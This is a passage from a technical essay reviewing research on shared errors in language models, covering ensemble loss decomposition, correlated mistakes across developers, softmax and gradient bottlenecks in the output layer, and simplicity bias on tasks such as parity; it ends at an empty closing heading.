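### Averaging the runs

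Another way to separate chance from shared error is to average several models into an ensemble, which cancels errors that differ from run to run. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the avoidable loss this way. If L̄ is the average loss of the individual models, L_ens the loss of the ensemble and E the entropy of the text, then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E).

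The first bracket measures disagreement among the models, which averaging removes, and the second measures the shared error that remains. The researchers tested Pythia and several other model families on web text from August 2026, so the measure doesn't depend on counts from the training corpus.

The disagreement and the shared error both shrank as models grew, but the shared error shrank faster in all six fitted series. In one series of models trained on web pages, ten times as many parameters would cut the disagreement by about 31% and the shared error by about 42%. The share of error due to chance therefore grows with size, which is the opposite of what Izzo's comparison suggests. The most likely reason is that the two comparisons measure error differently. Distance from a context's only recorded continuation does not fall to zero as a model improves, whereas avoidable loss on new text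 does.

This result depends on the value of E, which nobody knows exactly. A lower value would make the shared part larger and slower to shrink, and at some plausible values chance's share grows only slightly.

Shared error is still substantial. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested did worse than one larger model with the same total number of parameters. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) had found something similar for image and language models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. Averaging narrow networks removed the variation caused by their starting parameters, but the average still predicted worse than one wide network. They used each training example only once and measured loss on examples the network had not yet learned from, so sound generalization cannot explain the deficit, which is a real error that narrow networks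 share because of their size.

These methods work only if the runs are independent. *Pre-training under infinite compute (2025)* describes five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together.

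Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that runs that share the first half of their training show 63% less disagreement than fully independent ones. Someone who retrains only the last stage of a model with new seeds will therefore underestimate how much models vary by chance, and may mistake an accident of the shared early training for a bias of all such models.

### Predicting the direction from word counts

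Even if all runs share an error, its direction might be unpredictable. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested whether counts of short phrases, called n-grams, could reproduce a model's predictions. Nguyen's rules use up to seven preceding tokens, each of which is kept, dropped or replaced with a wildcard, giving 378 distinct rules. The best-fitting rule chose the same top token as the model 79% of the time for a small model of children's stories and 68% of the time for Wikipedia.

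Nguyen selects the rule after seeing the model's prediction, so these figures show how well the rules describe the model's predictions but not how well they could forecast them. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest matching phrase of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model trained on children's stories 57% of the time.

Across five training runs on differently shuffled data, predictions on which the runs agreed closely tended to be close to some n-gram rule, even when the full context was rare. The matching rule often used only the end of the context. This helps explain why the model's predictions depart from one-off counts, since it relies on shorter phrases that appear more often in the training data.

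*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 saved copies of models, taken at different points in training, with counts from the models' own training corpora. The models gave words that are common overall a higher probability than their 5-gram probability, which is based on how often a word follows the four words before it. Some of this difference is probably justified, because many four-word contexts are too rare to give reliable counts. But its direction could have been predicted from word frequencies alone.

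The tendency also appears outside transformers. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small models of three architectures on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 steps, any two models' log probabilities for words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. High correlation proves neither shared error nor accuracy. Two accurate models would also agree, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that PolyPythias runs moved sharply closer together early in training, when they were learning to reproduce overall word frequencies and made little use of context.

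### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these factors.

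Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples from its own distribution. The correction c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with equal accuracy that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Harder questions raised κ only slightly.

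Random error would not produce this much agreement. But both baselines assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, and test writers try to include plausible ones, so any two students with partial knowledge would share some mistakes. Errors in the answer key also add to the agreement, much as contexts that occur once do, because good models agree with each other and disagree with the key. Questions with wrong keys make up a growing share of the apparent errors as accuracy rises, which could account for some of the trend.

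Forecasting has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, two perfectly calibrated forecasters who both gave a 30% chance to an event that happened would have identical errors. The gap between models and people is suggestive, but a fair comparison would need both to answer the same questions.

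Goel and colleagues also found that the tendency of more accurate models to make more similar mistakes is stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Developers may be training their assistants toward a similar character, or using similar examples, including text from one another's models. As with the invented birthdays, though, a shared character would not by itself predict which wrong answer the models give.

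## What the output layer cannot express or learn

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and nearly all of them use the same kind of output layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities. This layer receives everything the network has computed about the text so far as a single list of D numbers, the hidden vector h. In large models D is a few thousand, while the vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more.

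Each token v has its own vector w_v, also of length D, which stays the same in every context. The token's score is the dot product h · w_v: multiply the two vectors number by number and add the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities,

p(v) = exp(h · w_v) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(h · w_u) over every token u in the vocabulary.

### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, showed that such a layer cannot produce every combination of distributions. For a context c, the log probability of a token is

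log p(v | c) = h_c · w_v − log Z_c.

These values form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. The dot products alone form a table of rank at most D, because every row is a combination of the same D rows, one for each position in the vectors. Subtracting log Z_c shifts every entry in a row by the same amount, which can raise the rank by at most 1, so the model's table has rank at most D + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context, no matter how large the rest of the network is or how long it trains.

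The smallest case has D = 1 and three tokens, so each token's vector is a single number. Whatever h is, the token with the middle number can never score higher than both others. Suppose a language has three contexts, and in each context a different token has probability 80% while the other two have 10% each. The true table has rank 3, but the model's table has rank at most 2, so the model will get at least one context wrong.

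Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language has a very high rank. The word "north" often comes before "korea" in world news but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they thought it unlikely that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all such dependencies. But a tiny random change to every entry will usually give a table the highest possible rank, so real language could exceed the limit by amounts too small to matter. We can't tell from the theorem which contexts will go wrong or by how much.

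As a remedy, Yang and colleagues computed several softmax distributions from different hidden vectors and averaged them. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the vectors, so the limit on rank disappears. On a standard collection of news text, this mixture of softmaxes lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. A mixture also changes how the network learns, so the gain may not have come from removing the limit on rank. *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* (2021), an empirical study of several such remedies, disputes that higher rank is closely correlated with better performance.

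### King, queen, man and woman

Chang and McCallum (2022) make a more specific prediction in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. Their example is a sentence about a jester who must choose whether to bow first to the woman or to the king. The next word should be "king" or "woman", with about equal probability.

Word vectors tend to form parallelograms. Contexts that favor "queen" over "king" also tend to favor "woman" over "man" by a similar factor, and a model can capture this by giving both pairs the same difference:

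w_king − w_queen = w_man − w_woman.

It follows that w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man. Taking the dot product of both sides with h shows that the scores of "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man". Exponentiating and dividing by Z² gives

p(king) p(woman) = p(queen) p(man).

This holds for every hidden vector, and so in every context. Suppose "king" and "woman" each get probability s. Then p(queen) and p(man) multiply to s², and two positive numbers whose product is s² add up to at least 2s. The four words together need at least 4s, so s cannot exceed 0.25. In the sentence, "king" and "woman" should get 50% each, but the layer's best option is to give all four words 25%, which doubles the perplexity from 2 to 4. Unequal probabilities do not avoid the limit, because the square roots of p(king) and p(woman) can add up to at most 1, so if "king" gets 64%, "woman"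 gets at most 4%.

This predicts that probability leaks to words that are related to the right ones but wrong in context. A wider layer does not help as long as the parallelogram is exact. "King" and "queen" provide a control for this prediction. They are adjacent corners of the parallelogram, not opposite ones, so they can get 49% each while "man" and "woman" get 1% each.

In real models, the parallelograms are only approximate. Chang and McCallum prove that a weaker form of the limit still holds. In their example, the parallelogram misses closing by a vector of length 0.01 and the hidden vector has length 20, so the two sums of scores can differ by at most 0.2. This raises the ceiling on equal shares only from 25% to about 26%. But the ceiling rises quickly as the mismatch grows. If the sums could differ by 5, each word could have 46%.

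Chang and McCallum studied this in practice with templates in which the next word could be either of two words from such a group of four. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on these sentences with its word vectors fixed, then tested it on pairs of words that had not appeared together in training. They repeated this with a mixture of three softmaxes. The table gives the perplexities for two kinds of word.

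| Possible next words | One softmax | Three softmaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite corners, such as Paris and Germany | 3.30 | 2.18 |
| Adjacent corners, such as Paris and France | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Opposite corners, such as king and woman | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| Adjacent corners, such as king and queen | 2.38 | 2.27 |

For capitals and countries, the results match the geometric prediction. Opposite corners were much harder than adjacent ones for the ordinary layer, and the mixture removed the difference. Opposite corners were also harder for family words, which include the paper's leading example, but the mixture hardly helped. Either the mixture failed to learn what it could in principle express, or most of the difficulty with those words has another cause.

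In one published example, the writer has visited Paris and Germany and is about to name the favorite. GPT-2 with one softmax gave Paris 89%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. These figures rule out an exact parallelogram, because p(Paris) p(Germany) is more than 20 times the largest possible value of p(France) p(Berlin). The layer could therefore have done somewhat better than the strict limit, but training did not produce an even split. Chang and McCallum's improved layer, which combines a mixture with other changes, gave Paris 54% and Germany 39%. This improved the estimate for Germany, but the probability wrongly given to France rose slightly, to 6.4%.

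Few sentences make opposite corners, such as "king" and "woman", about equally likely as the next word, and the effect on ordinary text is small. In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023), Chang, Yao and colleagues let GPT-2 use one hidden vector to score words already in the text and another to score all other words. "King" and "woman" then no longer compete with "queen" and "man" through the same vector. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell by about 2% in the small model and 1% in the medium one. The researchers report that the problem persists to some extent in GPT-3.5, a much larger model.

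### How wide does the layer need to be?

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured how much width matters by replacing the output layers of trained models. They froze everything else and trained new layers of restricted rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance began to drop noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The frozen network could not adapt to the narrower layer, so the experiment may overstate the width that a model needs if it trains with a narrow layer from the start.

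Several small models are narrower than that. Godey and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters got worse at prediction late in training. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best to 73.4% at the end. In the smaller models, the decline coincided with one direction in the output layer abruptly coming to dominate the others. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show which caused which.

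The researchers also estimated the dimension of text itself from tables of how often each token follows each four-token phrase. An approximation of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. This is only limited evidence for the suspicion that language has a high rank, because the tables hold probabilities while the theorem concerns log probabilities, and because phrases that occur only once add to the rank just by having different continuations. The experiment with frozen models is more relevant, and it found that a poor approximation of the original output layer often made predictions only slightly worse.

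There is a mathematical reason why such heavy compression does so little harm. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a layer with just two dimensions can give the most likely token in any context its correct probability, to any desired precision. If the token vectors lie at different points on a circle of radius 1, and the hidden vector points at the token that should be most likely, that token gets the highest score. When the hidden vector has length zero, all V tokens are equally likely. As it gets longer, the chosen token's probability rises smoothly toward 1, passing through the correct value on the way.

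This is consistent with the parallelogram, because the proof deals with only one token at a time. On the circle, the second most likely token is always a neighbor of the first, so two tokens on opposite sides can never be the top two. The softmax bottleneck can therefore distort second choices and the balance between alternatives, but it does not force a model to get its first choice wrong. Software that always picks the most probable token would in principle be unaffected. However, a trained model's vectors need not lie on a circle, and a token whose vector is surrounded by others may never come first. Godey and Artzi cite earlier work that found such cases to be rare.

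### Gradients through a narrow layer

If the layer can express the right first choice, it may still be hard to train. A language model learns by gradient descent: after each prediction, the training software works out how the loss would change with each parameter and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The calculation begins at the scores. For the token that actually came next, the gradient is p(v) − 1, and for every other token it is p(v). That makes V numbers, which together form the vector g. To reach the rest of the network, they must pass back through the output layer, which reduces them to D:

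gradient for h = Wᵀg,

where W is the table of token vectors. Any part of g at right angles to all D columns of W has no effect on the hidden vector.

Godey and Artzi measured the lost part of the gradient g in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models and found that it has 95 to 99% of the length of g. They describe this as a loss of 95 to 99% of the training signal, but more than 1 to 5% of the length survives. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. If the lost part has 95% of the length of g, the surviving part has 31%, or 14% if the lost part has 99%. The paper reports cosine similarities between g and the surviving part of mostly 0.1 to 0.3, which fit these figures.

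The surviving part of the gradient is distorted so that it also raises the probability of related words, as with the parallelogram. Godey and Artzi examined the gradients that GPT-2 models receive from a sentence giving John Wayne's date of birth, 26 May 1907. When the next token was "May", the compressed gradient also pushed up other months, along with "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". When it was "1907", the gradient pushed up nearby years. For "Wayne", it pushed up "Rooney" and "Bruce", as in Wayne Rooney and Bruce Wayne. Later examples can correct these side effects, so they are most likely to persist where the training data has few examples, but one sentence is not enough evidence to establish that.

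To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All had the same six-layer network, with hidden vectors of length 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They differed only in the rank of the output layer, which doubled from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Models with higher ranks learned faster throughout training. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, a sixteenfold speedup. The weighted average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 41.4 at rank 32 to 48.5 at rank 1,024, but only to 49.4 at rank 4,096. Most of the benefit came below a rank of about 1,000, as in the earlier experiment with frozen models.

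This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because a lower-rank layer also restricts what the model can express. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in a much smaller model, with 2.26 million parameters and hidden vectors of length 96. Halving the rank of the gradient sent back to the network, while the output layer worked normally, raised the loss by 0.06 on average over five seeds. Halving the rank of the layer itself raised it by 0.18. If the proportions were similar in the 2-billion-parameter models, most of the harm there would come from the change to the layer itself, not the lower-rank gradient. It is unknown whether they are similar, because those models are nearly a thousand times larger.

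Murugan also points out that the part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden vector still changes the output layer's own token vectors. When Murugan removed it from those updates in another small model, the loss rose by 0.63, more than in any other test on that model. In a separate test, adding thousands of output tokens that never occurred in the text did no harm, although it made the layer much narrower relative to the vocabulary.

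### The SpamLang experiment

Godey and Artzi's most striking evidence comes from SpamLang, an artificial language in which each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times. After the first symbol, a model only has to copy. The two-dimensional construction shows that a transformer can express this solution for a vocabulary of any size. The researchers trained models on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. The models had 106 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, and hidden vectors of length 576. They learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols they failed at every learning rate the researchers tried, and a model given one symbol to continue soon began producing others.

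Each symbol should have appeared about 300 times, but Murugan notes that those appearances came in blocks of 64, so each symbol was in an average of only 4.9 separate sequences. To test whether this matters, Murugan trained a very simple model to match each symbol with an arbitrary partner. The model learned all the pairs when each symbol's 128 appearances were in separate sequences, but got only 27% right when they were in two sequences of 64 appearances each.

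This objection is serious but not decisive. Arbitrary pairs have to be learned one by one, whereas all of SpamLang follows a single rule, which is to repeat the last symbol. How far a model can use that rule depends on whether each symbol has the same vector for input and output. If the two vectors are separate, they start out unrelated, and the model must learn to connect them for each symbol, much as in Murugan's test. If they are the same, one rule could work for nearly every symbol. Godey and Artzi tried both arrangements and found little difference, which is hard to explain by a shortage of examples for each symbol.

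A second paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), extends the experiment by adding a component that can copy a token from earlier in the text without using the ordinary output layer. With a vocabulary of about 512,000 symbols, a standard model reached 34% accuracy on SpamLang, while the model with the new component solved it. This success alone is weak evidence about gradients, because a component designed for copying is expected to do well at a copying task. Two other results are more useful. Blocking the gradient from the component to the rest of the network removed most of the component's benefit on ordinary text. The component also gave no benefit in models that read text as individual bytes, which have only 257 possible tokens and therefore no bottleneck.

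Both results are what we would expect if the narrow layer impedes training, but each also has a simpler possible explanation. Blocking the gradient prevents the network from learning to produce vectors that make copying easy, and copying a single byte is less helpful than copying a whole word. The compression of the gradient is well established, but researchers still dispute how much it harms large models.

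### Izzo's low-rank test

Izzo tested the limit on expression directly. If the output layer's width prevented the Pythia models from matching the corpus, then no set of vectors of that width should match it well. To find the best such set, Izzo gave each context in the earlier sample, and each token, its own vector of length 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Izzo then trained all these vectors to reproduce the corpus distributions, with no network to compute a context's vector from its words.

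On this sample, the result came far closer to the corpus than any trained Pythia model did, including the 12-billion-parameter one, so an output layer of ordinary width could express much closer distributions than the models learned. Izzo concludes that the trained models smooth the corpus distributions more than the bottleneck can explain.

The test was easier than a real model's task, which is to use the same token vectors for billions of contexts. Izzo replies that the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in the corpus, close to the 300 billion predictions the models made in training. But a few very common phrases account for much of that total, and the number of different contexts determines the rank. Many of the sampled contexts also have only one recorded continuation, and the circle construction shows that such cases need just two dimensions. Reporting the result separately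 for frequent contexts with many continuations would make the test more demanding.

Izzo's test also bears on the gradient bottleneck. If Izzo trained the vectors by gradient descent, as is usual, the gradient for every context's vector passed through a layer as narrow as a real model's. In that case, the compression might have slowed training, but it did not prevent a good fit.

### Limits of expression and limits of training

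In models with hidden vectors longer than about 1,000, the evidence suggests that training causes most of the distortion. Their output layers can express much better approximations to the corpus than the models reach, and widening the layers further brings modest gains. The limit on expression probably matters more in small models, and in sentences that call for two words at opposite corners of a parallelogram. The compressed gradient is only one part of training. A real network also has to compute its hidden vector from the text with parameters shared among all contexts, and networks' general tendency to learn simple patterns first may explain more of the gap than the output layer does.

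Both limits depend on the width of the output layer and on regularities in the text that every run learns, so they affect base models, and a new seed would not remove them. Neither involves a character, but they can produce output that a reader could easily mistake for prejudice. Chang and McCallum suggest that if 60% of the characters in a corpus are male, a model that has trouble balancing "king" against "woman" might choose male characters more than 60% of the time. They did not test this example, but the experiment with capitals shows how one could tell such a limit from a persona. Anyone who attributed the errors to a persona would have to explain why a character finds it harder to stay undecided between Paris and Germany than between Paris and France, and why the difficulty goes away when researchers replace the output layer.

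## Simple patterns learned first, complex ones late or never

A neural network may be very hard to train on a function that it can express. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The string 10110 has three ones, so the answer is yes, and flipping any bit reverses the answer. Some settings of a transformer's parameters compute parity, but training rarely finds them when the strings are long. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions sooner and more easily than complex ones.

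### Sensitivity

The word "simple" needs a definition that doesn't depend on what networks happen to learn. For yes/no functions of bit strings, one common measure is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer:

s(f, x) = number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits in a string that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. On 40-bit strings, parity has an average sensitivity of 40, the highest possible. A function with randomly chosen outputs has about 20, the parity of four chosen bits has 4, and a function that returns the first bit has 1.

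Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. When they drew the parameters at random from a wide range, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, much lower than that of the LSTMs' functions. They also trained both networks on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, but the transformers' functions were still less sensitive once both networks had fitted every label.

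The two architectures also succeeded on different tasks. Given 30,000 labeled strings of 40 bits, LSTMs learned parity easily, while transformers struggled. When only four of the bits determined the label, transformers learned the rule, but LSTMs memorized the training strings and did little better than chance on new ones. This contrast disappeared on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers trained to classify the sentiment of reviews were not consistently less sensitive than LSTMs.

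*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why transformers have trouble with parity. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. In an average over n positions, flipping one bit typically moves the result by only about 1/n. To reverse its answer, the network must magnify that change. It can do this through layer normalization, which rescales its internal vectors, but extreme magnification also amplifies any slight error in the parameters.

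Their theorem makes this precise. Let T_θ(x) be the output of a transformer with parameters θ, coded as 1 or −1, and let Δ be a tiny random change to the parameters. For very long inputs, and for networks much wider than they are deep,

E[(T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²] ≥ (average sensitivity of T_θ)/n − a small term.

For parity, the right side is close to 1, the same change as if the output collapsed to an uninformative 0. Solutions to parity are therefore isolated points that training is unlikely to find. For majority, the question of whether a string has more ones than zeros, average sensitivity grows only like √n. The bound therefore shrinks toward zero as strings get longer, and transformers do learn majority.

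The theorem describes the area around a solution, not the path that training takes. It also covers transformers that read in both directions, whereas language models read only from left to right. Still, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that small transformers fail to fit even their training data on parity, which suggests that the problem lies in training and not in what the architecture can express.

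### Spectral bias

Neural networks also tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, a preference called spectral bias. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and so contributed 100 times as much to the squared error. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also measured this bias in modern image classifiers.

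There is a theory of why this happens in very wide networks. Training changes each parameter of such a network so little that its output depends on the parameters almost linearly. Reducing the squared error then follows the equation

de/dt = −K e,

where e is the list of errors on the training examples, and K records how much correcting the output for one example also changes the output for another. Some patterns of error keep their shape under this equation and only shrink. Any error is a sum of such patterns, and Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that each one has its own rate:

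error_i(t) = error_i(0) · exp(−rate_i × t).

Suppose a model learns one pattern at a rate of 1 and another at a rate of 0.01. After 100 units of time, almost none of the error on the first pattern remains, but exp(−1), or 37%, of the error on the second does. Differences this large are realistic. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave of frequency 50 takes 100 times as long as one of frequency 5.

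Sensitivity is closely related to frequency. Every function of a bit string is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The size of a subset corresponds to frequency, so parity over the whole string has the highest frequency. A function's average sensitivity is the average size of the subsets in its sum, weighted by their squared coefficients.

### Most parameter settings give simple functions

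A separate claim concerns how many parameter settings produce each function, not how fast training reaches it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that parameters picked at random are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose we picked parameters at random and kept only those that fit the training set S. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending with a function f that fits is

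P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the share of all parameter settings that produce f. Among functions that fit the data equally well, the one with the most settings wins. Nobody trains networks this way, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training ends at particular functions with roughly these probabilities.

The two claims imply different remedies. If an error remains because the network learns the relevant component slowly, longer training on the same data should shrink it. If many more parameter settings produce the simple function than the complex one, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still give the simple, wrong answer on new inputs until more data rules that answer out.

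Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random yes/no functions of 10-bit strings, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, meaning that flipping one input bit changed the output less often, and the gap was largest with the fewest examples. This doesn't settle why training produced those functions, because transformers could also reach a simple fit first if they learn complex functions more slowly.

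### Word frequencies before grammar

First-order statistics of text are the frequencies of single tokens, second-order statistics involve pairs of tokens, and so on. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that networks learn the low-order statistics of their data before the higher-order ones, and called this the distributional simplicity bias.

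Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the idea on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated one set of texts in which tokens had the same frequencies as in the Pile but came in random order, and another in which each token depended only on the one before. They measured the models' loss on both sets at many points in training.

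A model should do well on the scrambled text when it has learned only token frequencies, and badly once it predicts grammatical text. As expected, the loss reached a low between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The low came earlier for the scrambled text than for the text with correct pairs. Training runs with different seeds gave nearly the same curves, so chance does not explain the order.

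The loss later fell again, especially in larger models. By then they could apparently tell from the first part of a strange text what the rest would be like. At about the same point in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss began to drop over the course of each sequence.

Michaelov and colleagues found a similar order in their larger collection of models. They predicted each model's log probability for a word from the word's overall frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The weight on overall frequency rose sharply at first, then fell as the weight on the four preceding words grew, and finally both levelled off. When the weight on frequency peaked, these three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log probabilities. They still explained at least half of it at the end of training, even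 in the largest models. Smaller models' predictions stayed closer to plain word frequency.

Other researchers divide training into phases by what happens inside the network. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes 2025 work by Li and colleagues that found a warm-up phase, a phase in which internal representations spread out, and one in which they become more compressed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that reordering the training text changed how long models spent in each phase but not the sequence of phases. These results suggest that training follows a regular course, but they don't predict which words a model will get wrong.

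### Is it simplicity or frequency?

In text, a phrase can't occur more often than any word or shorter phrase inside it. "Of the", for example, is at most as common as "the". Models might therefore learn shorter patterns first because they are simple, or merely because they have seen them more often. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that the real bias is toward patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes those patterns simple.

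In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters and tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models chose the country that the text had mentioned more often. They then tended to choose by position, naming the first or the last country in the question, whichever country that was. They chose the larger country only later in training.

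The training data combined ordinary text with synthetic sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never stopped choosing by position. At 0.1%, the models learned to compare correctly after about 2,500 steps. At 1%, they learned within the first 1,000 steps, without first going through a phase of choosing by position.

Next, they selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for often-mentioned countries became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the synthetic sentences too. The models also learned the correct comparison sooner. Frequency therefore causes at least this error. It explains the position phase less well, because every pair appeared in both orders in the test. "Name the first country" is a very simple rule, and the models may have used it until they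 had enough examples to learn a better one.

Chan and colleagues changed how often things occurred but not how complex the rule was. The parity task instead varies the rule's complexity by changing how many bits count. The 30,000 training strings were of the same kind whether four bits counted or all 40, but the frequency of each pattern was not quite constant. With four relevant bits, there are 16 patterns to learn, and each appears about 1,875 times. With 40, there are about a trillion patterns, and hardly any appears twice.

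Majority is a better comparison because it also depends on every bit, so its full patterns are just as rare as parity's, yet transformers learn it. Each bit gives a little evidence about the majority, but only the whole string gives any evidence about parity. Rarity alone can't explain the failure on parity, especially since LSTMs learned parity from equally rare patterns. So complexity matters in its own right, at least in small networks.

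A similar experiment for language would add two invented rules to a training corpus. Under the first, the ending of a made-up verb would depend on one earlier word. Under the second, it would depend on a combination of two earlier words, neither of which was informative alone. Each word in the first rule and each combination in the second would have to appear equally often. If the second rule took longer to learn, complexity would be the cause, and varying the counts would show how many extra examples offset the added complexity.

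In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) controlled how often chosen properties occurred in texts from artificial languages. They found that merely correlating a property's frequency with how well it was learned led to incorrect conclusions. Few people run such experiments on large models because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, retraining them on altered data is expensive.

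### Simple for which network?

Parity is hard for a transformer but easy for an LSTM, which can store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that simplicity bias depends on common components, including layer normalization and the functions that neurons apply to their inputs, and that networks can be built to adjust or avoid this bias. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* shows that a two-layer network whose neurons lack an adjustable constant term can't represent odd frequencies, even low ones.

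Simplicity is a risky explanation because it becomes circular if we call a function simple just because a network learned it quickly. Sensitivity avoids this problem because we can compute it before training. But it works as a predictor only for architectures already known to favor low sensitivity, and it's harder to define for a paragraph of text than for a string of bits.

Another objection is that parity stops being hard when a model can write down its intermediate results. The model can go through the bits one at a time and record whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low for strings of any length. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to work this way, the solutions were no longer isolated, even for strings of about 300 bits. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity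 Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single training step if it receives the correct intermediate answers. Without those answers, any gradient-based training method needs a great many steps.

Simplicity bias therefore limits what a transformer readily learns to compute in a single pass, which is how a base model produces each next-token distribution. It is a much weaker guide to what a model can work out over several hundred tokens of reasoning. Asking a model the same questions with and without written steps would test this difference. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) offers a strict way to score such a test, the "zero-error horizon", which is the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. Parity is one of the paper's example problems.

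Scores of this kind could also have causes other than a learning bias. A tokenizer that merges several bits into one token could produce the same failures. A model with a careless character would also do better when made to show its work, and it would get parity wrong more often than majority, because miscounting by one always changes the parity but rarely changes the majority. The small transformers in the parity experiments are better evidence of a learning bias, since they had neither merged tokens nor a character.

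### What this predicts for large base models

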